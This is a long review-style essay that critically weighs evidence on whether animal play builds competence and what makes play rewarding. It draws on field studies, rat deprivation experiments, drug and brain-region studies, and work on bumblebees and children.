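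The definition of play makes this problem worse. Burghardt's fifth criterion requires that the animal be fed, healthy and free of serious stress when it starts to play. A sick or starving animal will therefore usually play less, and it is also more likely to die, so we should expect playful animals to live longer even if play doesn't help them survive.

The other difficulty is that nearly all the animals in these studies play. Comparing them can show whether extra play helps, but not what would happen to an animal that never played. Suppose an animal's skill, as a share of the most it could reach, is 1 − e^(−h), where h is its weekly hours of play. An animal that plays three hours a week reaches 95% of its potential, and one that plays six hours reaches 99.8%. Researchers would struggle to detect that difference in the wild, even though an animal that never played would have no skill.

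Play may also show no link to the number of offspring because natural selection has already adjusted the amount of play well. If so, playing a little more should do about as much harm as good, and the most playful animals should have no more offspring than the others. This doesn't apply to the skill that play is supposed to train. If wrestling makes better fighters, an animal that wrestles more should usually fight a little better, even if the energy it used leaves it no better off overall.

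### Movement skills

Young animals that play more tend to learn to move well sooner, and the macaques are probably the best evidence that play contributes to this. If good nutrition explained both their play and their skill, the playful macaques should also have grown faster, but they grew more slowly. Lee says the study was the first to establish that play causes skills to develop, which is too strong because nobody assigned the macaques to play more or less. Some may have been more active from birth, which could have led them to play more, grow less and climb earlier even if they learned nothing from play.

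Much of the other evidence comes from Belding's ground squirrels, which live in mountain meadows in the western United States. They are convenient to study because the young play mostly in the two weeks after they first leave the burrow, and almost always with their littermates. *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* (2004) reports tests of the squirrels' motor skills at the beginning and end of this period. Those that played at high rates improved more. Squirrels with many playmates were also more skilled at the end than those with few, as we would expect if varied experience is especially useful.

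But heavier squirrels played more, so their condition could account for some of the improvement. The researchers also put out boxes of different sizes and found that the young climbed larger ones as the weeks passed. They suggest that the squirrels chose the most challenging task available. Alternatively, the larger boxes may have become easier to climb as the squirrels grew.

Chimpanzees that play more reach some milestones earlier. *The relationship between social play and developmental milestones in wild chimpanzees* (2017) uses 33 years of records from Gombe National Park in Tanzania. Infants that spent more of their time in social play were younger when they first rode on their mothers' backs, travelled on their own, moved away from their mothers, groomed relatives other than their mothers, and tried to mate.

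Early independence could lead to more play as easily as the reverse, because an infant that can already leave its mother has more chances to find a playmate. The milestones also all occur early in life. Reaching one a few months sooner may be useful to a young chimpanzee, but we can't tell from this whether it became a more capable adult.

The timing of play in wild orangutans suggests that it is practice. Kunz and colleagues found that solitary play was most frequent in the first four years and almost ended by weaning, at six or seven. Young orangutans played less at climbing and swinging at about the age when they began to travel without being carried. At Suaq, where feeding is complicated and regularly involves stick tools, they kept playing with objects to a later age. We would expect this if orangutans stop practising a skill once they have learned it, but the comparison doesn't show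 that the most playful ones became the best climbers or tool users.

### Docility and caution

Play also seems to be associated with changes in how young squirrels respond to danger. Hurst-Hopf, Monroy Montemayor and colleagues (2023), in *Juvenile social play predicts docility in Belding's ground squirrels*, held each squirrel for 30 seconds and counted how many seconds it stayed still. They tested 90 juveniles from 19 litters when the squirrels first came above ground and again about two weeks later. On average, the juveniles struggled more the second time, and this increase tended to be larger in the more playful ones. Each additional play interaction per hour was associated with a further drop in stillness of about 6% of the squirrel's first score.

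Differences in play accounted for 18% of the variation in this change, a correlation of about 0.42. Body weight can't explain a correlation that large in this sample. Weight's correlation with play was at most 0.24 in either direction, so by the formula above, weight could produce a correlation of at most 0.24 between play and docility, even if it determined docility completely. Some other factor could still be responsible, such as an energetic temperament that causes both the early play and the later struggling.

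The link also lasted beyond the first summer. Hurst-Hopf and colleagues tested 23 squirrels as yearlings, and the amount of play the year before accounted for 26% of the variation in docility. With so few animals, the true figure could be much lower or higher. A squirrel that struggles also isn't obviously more competent than one that keeps still. Hurst-Hopf and colleagues note that quick, active responses may be better in stable surroundings, while waiting and gathering information may be better in unpredictable ones.

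A later study of the same species is one of the few in which researchers changed how much wild animals played. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, randomly divided 21 litters into three equal groups. Whenever squirrels in one group played during an observation session, an observer walked towards them until they stopped. In another group, an observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. Observers did not disturb the third group. The final sample was 115 juveniles.

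The interruptions made the first group play less often and for shorter periods. To measure caution, a person walked towards each squirrel and marked where it was when it noticed them and when it fled. Over the play period, the distance at which squirrels fled increased in all three groups, but it increased less in the group whose play had been interrupted. The distance at which they noticed the person showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

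Ryan and colleagues assigned the groups at random, so the squirrels' condition is unlikely to explain the result. But the interruption and the test were almost identical, since in both a person walked towards the squirrel at one metre per second. Squirrels in the first group had experienced this many times without harm, so they may simply have learned that an approaching person is not dangerous.

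The group that observers walked through every five minutes was meant to rule this out, but the observers did not target particular squirrels, and Ryan and colleagues describe the walks as infrequent and mild. A test with a different threat, such as a model hawk or recorded alarm call, would separate the effect of less play from the effect of getting used to people.

### Fighting, rank and friendship

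If play is practice for adult life, its benefits should be visible in meerkats. They live in groups that depend on cooperation, and a few animals in each group do most of the breeding, so winning a dominant position brings large benefits. In her doctoral thesis, *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, Sharpe (2005) therefore tested in a wild population whether play improves fighting ability or strengthens relationships.

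She found no sign of either. Play fighting did not improve a meerkat's later fighting skill. Animals that won the dominant breeding position had played no more often when young than the littermates they defeated, and had done no better in play. Play did not make playmates less aggressive towards each other. Playful meerkats did not stay in their group longer or do more of its shared work. Young meerkats that left to find a new group had played no more with the companions they left with than with comparable animals they didn't join.

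Sharpe found no link between play and fighting success in meerkats. This is informative because well-fed meerkats play more, and we would expect them to fight better too, so a link could have appeared even if play taught nothing. She also compared winners with their own littermates, which avoided many of the differences between families that could hide or imitate an effect. She could still have missed a small benefit, though, because only a few meerkats ever win a breeding position.

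Sharpe argued that play probably doesn't improve fighting skill or group harmony in any mammal, because both are so valuable to meerkats that they would use play to gain them if they could. But meerkats may learn to fight in some other way, or need so little practice that ordinary play is enough for all of them. Sharpe suggested instead that play promotes the growth of the cerebral cortex, but this rests partly on brain research in rats and not on a test in meerkats.

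Research on yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels of the Rocky Mountains, seems to suggest the opposite. According to The Scientist's *Behavior Brief*, researchers in Colorado recorded more than 27,000 playful and serious social interactions and found that the marmots that won when they played tended to be dominant later in life.

The practice hypothesis predicts that marmots that play more will do better later, but the researchers compared marmots by their rank in play, not by how much they played. A marmot that is large or aggressive for its age will probably win its play fights and, later, its serious ones, even if it learns nothing from either. Play could still be useful if it lets marmots settle who is stronger before they can seriously hurt each other, but then it would reveal differences in ability without creating them. In meerkats, play apparently doesn't reveal those differences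 either, since future winners did no better in play than the littermates they later defeated.

### Mating and survival

The most direct evidence linking play to adult success comes from male bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Adult males there work together to reach and mate with females, and young males act out versions of this in play years before they mature. Some play the male's part, called the actor role, and when they play with females they make the "pops" that adult males use to herd females. Holmes reports in *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins* that males that spent more time in the actor role as juveniles fathered more calves as adults.

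The researchers followed individual young males for hours at a time over two years and recorded their sounds with underwater microphones, according to the Sarasota Dolphin Research Program's *Playful Young Male Dolphins in Western Australia*. They could link this behaviour to later fatherhood because the wider project had collected 28 years of observations and 32 years of genetic and other data, as Discover's *Dolphins Who Practice Courtship When Young Reproduce More as Adults* reports. The University of Bristol's *Juvenile dolphins who play together are more successful adults* calls such evidence rare, understandably, given how long it takes to gather.

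Practice is a plausible explanation, because the young males rehearse the same movements and sounds that they later need, and sometimes synchronise their actions with a partner. But Discover also reports that adult alliances begin to form when the dolphins are young. A male with good allies may get more chances to take the actor role and, as an adult, more help in reaching females. His friendships would then explain both how often he plays that role and how many offspring he has. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing males with equally strong alliances but different amounts of play.

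Hurst-Hopf and colleagues summarise several weaker hints from other species that play benefits reproduction or survival. For example, female ground squirrels that played more when young defended their territories more intensely as yearlings and were more likely to raise a litter. They may have gained skill or confidence from play, but heavier young also played more in the 2004 study of this species, and body reserves are useful to a mother.

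Robert and Johanna Fagen found that more playful brown bear cubs in Alaska were more likely to survive to the following summer, and later reported a link with long-term survival too. One suggestion is that play relieves stress, which could help cubs survive without necessarily making them more skilled at anything. But cubs that are already ill usually play less, so we should expect playful cubs to survive more often even if play doesn't help them.

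Elissa Cameron and colleagues found that feral horse foals that played more were in better condition and more likely to survive. They argue that mothers who invest more in their foals improve the foals' condition by enabling them to play more. But extra milk could also improve a foal's condition directly, with more play as a side effect. The macaques that played more grew more slowly, so the relationship between play and physical development seems to differ between species.

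The evidence that play builds competence is therefore strongest for movement skills in early life. The evidence that it improves adult mating success comes mainly from one impressive but ambiguous study of dolphins, and the most thorough test of whether it improves fighting ability or social bonds found no benefit. Because these studies measured particular abilities, they give us little reason to think that play makes an animal more capable in general. We would need to know that it does before treating play as evidence that selection favours a broad drive for competence.

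## Experiments that change how much young animals play

In captivity, researchers can control how much an animal plays, which they can rarely do in the wild. They can take away its toys, its playmates or just the chance to wrestle, and then test it as an adult. But they have struggled to take away play without taking away anything else.

### Kittens with and without toys

In *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation*, Caro (1980) tested whether playing with objects, such as pouncing on a ball, helps kittens learn to hunt. He compared kittens raised with toys and kittens raised without them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the two groups were equally successful hunters as adults.

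In a thesis on how cats develop into predators, Caro reports that cats did catch prey better as adults if they had met prey as kittens, especially with their mother present. But they specialised in the kind of prey they already knew and were hardly any better at catching other kinds. If practice on one kind of prey barely transfers to another, it isn't surprising that practice on a toy doesn't transfer to prey either.

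Caro's result shows that a cat does not need toys to become a competent hunter, and it makes a large benefit from them unlikely. It is stronger evidence than Sharpe's finding that playful meerkats fight no better than less playful ones, because the kittens did not choose whether they had toys. But a kitten without toys can still stalk its littermates, so the experiment tested only object play. The result also fits Mallpress and Špinka's model of young predators, in which play was rarely worthwhile.

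Knowable Magazine describes a similar finding from 2020 in captive Asian small-clawed otters. Those that juggled stones most were no better than the others at getting food out of a tennis ball or from under a screw-top lid. This is weaker evidence than Caro's because the researchers didn't change how much the otters juggled.

### Raising rats without playmates

Most experiments on social play use rats. Rats wrestle most when they are about four to six weeks old and much less after puberty, so an experimenter has to prevent play for only a few weeks. The simplest way is to house each young rat alone.

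Sergio Pellis, a behavioural neuroscientist at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, told Knowable Magazine that rats raised like this are worse at fighting, mating and coping with unfamiliar surroundings. They also tend to have poorer short-term memory and impulse control, and they are slower to notice or react to another rat's threats. Their prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for decisions and social behaviour, is less developed.

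The standard objection to isolation experiments is that isolation removes much more than play. In *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023) point out that an isolated rat loses all social contact and suffers extra stress. In many experiments the rats were still living alone when tested as adults, so their behaviour could reflect their current isolation rather than their isolation when young. Most of these experiments used only one sex, usually males.

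In *Social Housing Improves Dairy Calves' Performance in Two Cognitive Tests*, calves housed alone learned a task as well as calves housed in pairs, but made more errors when the rule was reversed. The paper's explanation, which doesn't mention play, is that a companion makes life less predictable, and an animal raised in predictable surroundings may get little practice at changing its behaviour.

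Researchers have responded with designs that each remove some of these confounds:

| How the young rat lives | Confound removed | What still differs, besides play |
|---|---|---|
| Alone until tested as an adult | None | All company, stress, loneliness during the test |
| Alone while young, then in company | Loneliness during the test | All company in youth, stress |
| Alone, with an hour of play a day | Complete lack of company | Company for the other 23 hours |
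| With an adult, which rarely plays | Living alone | The companion's age and size |
| With a young rat of a less playful strain | Living alone, the companion's age | The companion's temperament |
| Next to a sibling, behind a barrier with holes | Lack of a young companion to see, hear and smell | Grooming, huddling, freedom to move |

### An hour of play a day

Bijlsma, Omrani and colleagues, in *Social play behavior is critical for the development of prefrontal inhibitory synapses*, isolated young rats during the weeks when they would have played most, then housed them with other rats again until adulthood. As adults, the rats did a probabilistic reversal task. In tasks of this kind, one of two options usually gives a reward and the other usually doesn't, and the two swap once the animal has consistently chosen the better one.

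The deprived rats earned about as many rewards as normal rats and completed more reversals. But they tended to repeat their previous choice and paid less attention to whether it had just been rewarded. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, a review of play in captive animals by St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025), interprets this simpler strategy as a sign of poorer flexibility.

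A cruder strategy can produce more reversals. Suppose that the better of two levers gives a reward on 80% of presses, and that the levers swap after a rat has pressed the better one eight times in a row. A rat that changes levers after every unrewarded press will complete such a run only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷), while a rat that ignores occasional misses will complete it every time. The second rat will be slower to notice the swap, but it may do just as well overall. So this experiment is good evidence that deprived rats decide differently, but it doesn't show that they decide worse. Their strategy might do worse on a task with less noise or more frequent swaps.

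Bijlsma and colleagues also recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex of deprived rats and found weaker inhibitory input, the signals that reduce a neuron's activity. When other isolated rats got an hour of play a day, their choices in the task partly recovered, but the inhibitory input did not. The recovery suggests that lack of play contributed to the change in strategy, since these rats were still alone for most of the day. But rats also sniff and groom each other when they are together, which could have helped. St John Wallis and colleagues suggest that either isolation itself had weakened the inhibitory input or an hour of play was too little to restore it.

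The same research group later found that the effects differ between parts of the prefrontal cortex and change over time, so a measurement in one place at one age may not represent the whole region (Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga, 2023, *Social play behavior shapes the development of prefrontal inhibition*). In another study, the group changed young rats' opportunities to take risks while playing and reported effects on both cognition and inhibitory signals in males and females, so the kind of play may matter as well as the amount (Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues, 2024, *Opportunities for risk‐taking during play alters cognitive performance and prefrontal inhibitory signalling*).

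### Companions that don't play

Researchers can deprive a young rat of play without isolating it by housing it with adults, which don't play with the young. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes an experiment in which Bell and colleagues housed young rats with one or three siblings, or with one or three adults. This design can separate the effect of playing from the effect of having several companions.

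Companionship and play seem to affect different parts of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, changes with the number and novelty of a rat's companions, according to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*. Play appears to affect the medial prefrontal cortex, nearer the midline, where it increases the normal pruning of neurons' branches. The same paper cites evidence that the amount of play matters less for this region and for social skills than how evenly the partners take turns. This helps interpret experiments that pair a rat with a peer from a less playful strain, because the rat has company its own age and can still play, but its partner may not take its turn.

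### A barrier that stops the wrestling

Marquardt and colleagues tried to prevent play while allowing as much other contact as possible. They divided the cages of some pairs of sibling rats with a clear plastic sheet containing 98 holes, each 1.5 cm across. The siblings could see, hear and smell each other and touch through the holes, but they couldn't wrestle. Other rats lived alone, and a control group lived in ordinary pairs. The rats lived this way from 26 to 40 days of age in one experiment and from 21 to 45 days in another. All of them then lived with companions until they were tested.

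The clearest effects were on mating in males, although they appeared on different measures in the two experiments. In the shorter experiment, males from behind the barrier and isolated males both mounted females at a lower rate than control males. In the longer one, they mounted fewer times in total, but the difference in rate was not statistically significant. Deprivation had no detectable effect on females' sexual behaviour, whether the researchers primed them with hormones or waited for their natural cycle.

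The most dramatic figure is that, after the longer deprivation, about 40% of deprived males did not ejaculate in either of two tests. The test statistics correspond to 4 of 10 males from behind the barrier and 5 of 13 isolated males, against 1 of 8 controls. Marquardt and colleagues compared each group with the 10% that decades of earlier research would predict, and both deprived groups were clearly abnormal by that standard. But comparing the barrier group directly with the controls gives much weaker evidence of an effect. If the barrier had no effect, a difference at least this extreme would occur about three times in ten.

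To measure aggression, the researchers put a smaller, unfamiliar male into each adult male's cage for 15 minutes and counted threats, attacks and other hostile acts. Isolated males were clearly more aggressive than controls (p = 0.005). Males from behind the barrier fell between the two groups, and their difference from controls just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). With ten males per group, the barrier result is suggestive at best. Only males took this test, so we can't tell whether deprivation makes females more aggressive too.

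Marquardt and colleagues consider the rise in aggression evidence against the idea that play is practice for fighting. I think it is weak evidence, because they counted how often a rat behaved aggressively towards an opponent more than 150 grams lighter, not how well it fought. A rat could be aggressive but unskilled, and Pellis describes deprived rats as worse fighters.

Deprived rats of both sexes remembered objects and recognised other rats as well as controls did, and they were no more anxious. Rats separated by a barrier took longer to free a cagemate from a box into which cold water dripped, but only in the first six of twelve daily tests, and each group had only four or five rats. The shorter deprivation also made males kept behind the barrier unusually eager to stay near another rat. Isolation and the longer deprivation did not have this effect, which is odd if lack of play is the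 cause.

Other researchers have found smaller effects than they expected. In *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, three weeks of isolation during the main period of play had only modest effects on behaviour, even in rats missing a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia. Sexual behaviour was again the exception, with isolation almost abolishing mounting in the rats without the gene.

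Marquardt and colleagues argue that results from different designs point to play itself as the cause. This is a good argument, because no single confound in the table affects all of the designs. It would be stronger if the experiments had measured the same things. The barrier experiments measured mating and aggression, the experiments with a daily hour of play measured decisions and inhibitory input, and those with adult companions measured the shape of neurons. For each skill, usually only one design goes much beyond simple isolation.

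### What play fighting might train

Pellis and his colleagues think researchers have looked for the wrong benefit. *Play fighting revisited* (2024), a review from the University of Lethbridge, describes play fighting as restrained competition. The animals compete for an advantage, but each has to let the other succeed sometimes or the game ends.

Rats aim for different parts of the body in play than in a serious fight. A fighting rat tries to bite its opponent's lower back, flanks or face. A playing rat tries to nuzzle the nape of its partner's neck and, if the partner doesn't defend itself, nuzzles the nape briefly and leaps away. The different targets lead to different movements, so this play seems a strange way to rehearse combat. For example, rats use a sideways approach to attack in a serious fight but to defend themselves in play.

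Animals restrain themselves during play in different ways. Some rodents and primates attack without guarding against a counterattack, a form of self-handicapping that makes it easier for the partner to reverse roles. Degus, South American rodents, kick each other as hard in play as in real fights, sometimes hurling the partner to the ground. After landing a kick in a real fight, a degu rushes in to bite, but in play it usually waits for its partner to get up.

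To keep such a game going, an animal has to notice how its partner is responding and hold back when it could win. Pellis proposes that play trains these abilities, which would explain why deprived rats misread threats and struggle to control their impulses, and why turn-taking matters more than the amount of play. Marquardt and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that a male that has never learned to respond to another rat's signals may fail to calm a confrontation.

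However, evidence that play requires restraint does not show that play teaches it. Perhaps only animals that already have good self-control can play this way. The argument therefore depends on the deprivation experiments, and the evidence on impulse control comes largely from isolated rats.

Play may be practice for mating in male rats, even if the practice hypothesis is wrong about fighting. Rats at play target the nape, which a courting male contacts before mounting a female, so the target comes from sex. Missed practice would explain why play-deprived males mount less, but not why deprived rats use a simpler strategy in a reversal task. An experiment could test this hypothesis by comparing rats with a species whose play targets come only from fighting. If play is rehearsal, deprivation should mostly impair fighting in that species and mating in rats.

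### Pigs that play to win

Pigs should be a favourable case for the idea that play trains fighting. They use the same targets and moves in play as in real fights, and a playing pig keeps attacking until its partner submits or runs away. But even pigs take turns to some extent. *Play fighting revisited* describes a study of young Visayan warty pigs in which the loser then attacked the winner about 30% of the time.

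*The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* is a study of piglets from 24 litters. The researchers counted the piglets' play fights before weaning, then staged contests between strangers at eight weeks and compared 19 pairs of playful pigs with 19 pairs of less playful ones. They expected playful pigs to be better at sizing up an opponent, so that the weaker pig would give up quickly when badly outmatched.

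Among playful pigs, contests took a greater toll when the loser was heavier, and a slightly greater toll when the winner was heavier. We would expect this if each pig fought until it reached its own limit, regardless of its opponent's strength. The heavier pig also tended to win, whereas weight didn't predict the winner among less playful pigs. The researchers suggest that play had taught the pigs about their own strength. But playful pigs' contests were no shorter and caused no fewer injuries, so it is unclear what they gained from this knowledge.

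The same paper cites an earlier study in which females that play-fought more won more contests later, while males that play-fought more won fewer. In *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, Turner, Weller and colleagues (2020) looked at whom each of 263 piglets played with. Pigs that received play from many partners had fewer skin wounds after a one-to-one contest (p = 0.01), but no other measure of a pig's position in the play network clearly predicted its injuries. They used at least four such measures and counted wounds at three points. If play had no effect, 12 independent tests would still have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower.

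These were only partly experiments on play, because the researchers let half the litters mix with another litter from two weeks of age but did not control how much any piglet played. The mixing had no detectable effect on how hard the staged contests were on the pigs, and a piglet's tendency to play with strangers did not affect its later wounds. The positive results come from differences between individual pigs, which good nutrition could also explain.

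### Pretend play in children

The evidence that pretend play makes children more capable later is also weak. Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed it in 2013 and found little sign that pretending improves language, self-control or social skills, and Lillard told Knowable Magazine that later research had not made the evidence clearer. St John Wallis and colleagues are more optimistic about flexibility, citing trials in which children got better at switching between tasks after seven or eight weeks of pretend or role play, and even after a single nine-minute session of physical play. But the children may have done better after nine minutes of play just because they were more alert, and the result doesn't show whether play produces more capable adults.

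### Which skills, and at what age

The strongest evidence that a skill depends on play comes from mating in male rats, and the sensitive period seems to be between about three and six weeks of age. Cats don't need object play to hunt. It is still unclear whether pigs need play to fight, because the researchers didn't prevent any of them from playing.

Timing within those few weeks may matter too. Marquardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which isolation from 22 to 28 days of age made male rats less sociable as adults, while isolation from 29 to 35 days did not. They suggest that lack of play early in this period makes males less sociable, while lack of play near the end makes them more sociable, so the two effects could have cancelled out in their longer experiment. They proposed this possible explanation after seeing their results, and nobody has yet tested it with barriers at each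 age.

The need for play also can't be universal, even among rodents, because house mice rarely play yet grow up able to mate and fight. Rats may depend on play only because their brains evolved in animals that always played. Similarly, an animal raised in the dark may never see properly, even though daylight isn't a form of training. If so, depriving rats of play would harm them even if play had never made rats more capable than their less playful ancestors.

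Pellis suspects that a young rodent needs only a little play for its prefrontal cortex to develop normally. If so, most of the wrestling that the most playful rats do adds nothing to that development, and their later competence can't explain why they keep seeking more play.

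## Experiments on what makes play rewarding to the animal

Vanderschuren, Achterberg and Trezza (2016), in *The neurobiology of social play and its rewarding value in rats*, argue that young rats play because they enjoy it. Researchers can test this indirectly by measuring whether a rat returns to places where it has played, how hard it works for a chance to play, and how it behaves after some hours without play.

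### Returning to a place and working for play

A place-preference test uses two connected chambers that look, feel or smell different. A rat plays with a partner in one and spends time in the other alone or with a partner that doesn't play. Later it can move freely between them. If it spends more time in the chamber where it played, researchers infer that playing was rewarding.

Rats might prefer a chamber just because they had company there, so the best versions of the test provide company in both chambers. Vanderschuren and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Calcagnetti and Schechter gave one of the partners a drug that stopped it playing. Rats about a month old preferred the chamber where they had met the playful partner. In a later experiment, rats developed no preference if their partner had received methylphenidate (Ritalin), which suppresses play but not a rat's interest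 in company.

Among ten rats, those that pinned their partners more often during the sessions later showed a stronger preference for the chamber where the sessions took place. The correlation was 0.66, but with so few rats the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.9. Sniffing and other social exploration had no clear relationship with the preference. Being pinned predicted the preference as well as pinning did (0.67), which we would not expect if rats mainly enjoyed winning. But rats take turns, so those that pin often probably get pinned often too, and ten animals are too few to separate the two effects.

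Two sessions with a playful partner were enough to create a preference. A partner behind a barrier, or a ball, also created one, but only after eight sessions.

To measure how much a rat wants to play, Achterberg, van Kerkhof and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting Roles of Dopamine*, trained rats to press a lever for short episodes of play. Each episode took more presses than the one before, and the test continued until the rat gave up. Rats that had spent 24 hours alone pressed more than those that had spent two. In *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, rats without the Neurexin1α gene also pressed more for play than normal rats. That test used only about nine animals, but it suggests how selection could strengthen the desire to play by acting on genes that affect motivation.

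How play compares with food is less clear. In the 1960s, Mason and colleagues offered two young chimpanzees a choice between food and social contact with an experimenter. Even when hungry, the chimpanzees chose play about half the time. Random choice would produce the same rate, although the chimpanzees chose food more often when they were hungry and preferred play to petting. In another series of experiments, rats strongly preferred high-carbohydrate food to time with another rat, according to *Characterization of nucleus accumbens dopamine dynamics during positive and negative operant reinforcement*. However, those experiments offered social contact in general, so they don't show how rats would rank wrestling.

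### The rebound after a few hours alone

Young rats play more after a short period of isolation. Three and a half hours alone produces about half the largest increase researchers have observed. The desire to play resembles hunger in that it grows while the animal is deprived of play.

An appetite for wrestling explains the rebound more simply than a drive to become more capable. A rat loses hardly any skill in three and a half hours of isolation, so if it played to become more capable, it should play about as much afterward as it did before. Isolation also deprives the rat of company, though, so some of the appetite may be for contact.

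### Wanting to play, enjoying it and doing it

Drugs can change how hard a rat works for play without changing how much it enjoys playing, or the reverse. Achterberg and Vanderschuren (2023), in *The neurobiology of social play behaviour*, review experiments that used the same drugs in several tests:

| Drug | Main action | Amount of play | Lever pressing for play | Preference for the play chamber |
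|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine | Activates opioid receptors | More | Unchanged | Stronger |
| Naloxone | Blocks opioid receptors | Less | Less | Blocked |
| Methylphenidate | Raises dopamine and noradrenaline | Less | More | Unchanged |
| GBR-12909 | Raises dopamine | Unchanged | More | Blocked |
| Atomoxetine | Raises noradrenaline | Less | Less | Unchanged |

Opioids, which include the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, seem to matter both for enjoying play and for wanting it. They affect play largely through the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that also responds to food, sex and addictive drugs. When researchers infused naloxone, an opioid blocker, into this region alone, morphine given to the whole body no longer increased play.

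Most surprisingly, rats given methylphenidate pressed a lever more for the chance to play, then played less when they got it. Blocking dopamine receptors removed the extra pressing but did not restore play. Blocking one type of noradrenaline receptor restored play but did not remove the extra pressing. Achterberg and colleagues conclude that dopamine increases the motivation to play, while noradrenaline reduces both the motivation and the play itself.

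The division is imperfect. Atomoxetine may reduce pressing only indirectly, because a rat that plays little has less reason to press. Nobody has explained why GBR-12909 blocked the place preference when other drugs that raise dopamine did not. Most of these experiments used males. In *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior*, young males and females played about equally but differed in how play activated this reward pathway.

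Drug experiments show that how much an animal plays is a poor measure of how much it wants to play. Drugs that slow the breakdown of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals make rats play more, but the rats do not work harder for the chance to play or more strongly prefer the place where they played.

### Play without a cortex

Rats can play without a cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is important for planning and complex learning. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, cite experiments from the 1990s that showed this and describe the effects of large cortical injuries on play as rather subtle. They looked for the control of play in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in calls, attack and escape.

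Rats make very high-pitched calls when people tickle them or play with them, and researchers treat these calls as a sign of positive mood. Gloveli and colleagues temporarily silenced the region in four rats. The rats called less when tickled and were less inclined to chase an experimenter's hand, a game that rats normally take up quickly.

The researchers then recorded from 85 neurons in five other rats. Some neurons, mostly in the sides of the region, fired strongly both when the experimenter tickled a rat's belly and when the rat chased the hand. A tickled rat lies on its back and moves little, while a chasing rat runs without being touched, so neither touch nor movement easily explains why the same neurons responded to both. When the researchers used light to silence the sides of the region in three rats, those rats wrestled less with others.

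The region is therefore necessary for normal play, but it might help produce the movements and calls rather than the desire to play. The cortex experiments are more relevant to what rats want. If a rat can play without a cortex, its play probably does not depend on an elaborate idea of the capable adult it could become. But surgeons removed the cortex from newborn rats in at least one of these experiments, and a brain injured that early can partly reorganise itself.

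Touch also seems to be part of what rats want from play. *Play fighting revisited* reports that numbing a rat's snout, or the nape that its partner tries to nuzzle, suppresses play. Rats may not need much practice to enjoy being touched. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats with less experience of play responded to tickling as positively as other rats did.

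### Bumblebees that roll balls

An explanation based on opioids in the nucleus accumbens or on the periaqueductal gray can't cover every animal that seems to play, because insects have neither region. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) let 45 bumblebees walk along a path from their nest to a feeding area. Nine wooden balls that could roll lay on one side of the path, and nine that were stuck to the floor lay on the other. The bees had unlimited food and could reach it without touching a ball.

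Over 18 days the bees rolled balls 910 times, and one bee accounted for 117 of those rolls. The bees never tried to feed from the balls, and males never tried to mate with them. Before its first roll, a bee was about equally likely to enter either side. Afterwards, about 61% of entries were to the side with movable balls.

A second group of 42 bees reached their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow. For half the bees only the blue chamber contained balls, and for the other half only the yellow one did. When the bees later had to choose between the two colours, with no balls in sight, they tended to choose the one they associated with balls (p = 0.026).

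The other chamber in the colour test was empty, so the bees may have preferred a place with objects in it, whether or not they could roll them. The first experiment helps with this problem because it also included fixed balls, and bees came to prefer the ones that moved. Together the two experiments are good evidence that bees find something about rolling balls rewarding, but not that rolling them feels like fun.

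Bees did not get faster at rolling objects with practice, although they do get faster at handling flowers. They may have improved in some way that speed does not capture, such as balance. If they didn't, a reward for getting better can't explain why they kept going back. A reward for control remains a possible explanation, because the objects moved when the bees acted on them.

### Exploring an object and playing with it

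The psychologist Corinne Hutt separated exploration from play in a 1966 experiment with nursery-school children. In a room with familiar toys, she gave them an unfamiliar one, a metal box with a lever, and watched them over several short sessions. For some of the children, moving the lever sounded a bell or a buzzer.

At first the children looked closely at the box while they handled it, but they did this less over the sessions. Once they knew the box, they began to use it in games, for example by running around the room and ringing the bell each time they passed. If a child discovered a new feature during a game, the child started inspecting the box again. Hutt described the move from inspection to games as a change from finding out what the object does to finding out what the child can do with it.

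The inspection resembles behavior driven by a novelty bonus, since it faded as the box became familiar. Such a bonus would not encourage the games, which began after most of the novelty had gone.

A reward for control would last longer than a novelty bonus. Suppose the lever moves in four directions and each produces a different sound. The child can then choose among four outcomes, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control. If the lever does nothing noticeable, the child has 0 bits. The working lever still offers 2 bits on the hundredth day, when a novelty bonus would have almost vanished.

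However, a child standing next to the box already has those 2 bits without touching the lever. A reward for having control would therefore give the child a reason to stay near the toy and keep it working, but not to ring the bell. It does not explain why children at play use their control. Because the reward is constant, it also does not explain why they eventually tire of a toy.

Galpayage Dona and colleagues apply the same distinction to their bees. Rolling increased for a few days before it fell, as play does in mammals. If the bees had only been exploring, rolling should have declined soon after they first encountered the balls.

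### When play stops

Danger can suppress play quickly. Gloveli and colleagues tickled rats on a high platform under bright light, a setting that makes rats anxious. The rats called much less, and the neurons that had responded most strongly to play and tickling fired less.

The effects of stress on play depend on how severe the stress is and how long it lasts. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* (2024) cites an experiment in which acute stress stopped rats playing while mild or chronic stress did not. More playful adult horses showed more signs of chronic stress. Kittens, rat pups and young rhesus monkeys have played more after separation from their mothers left them underfed or with less care.

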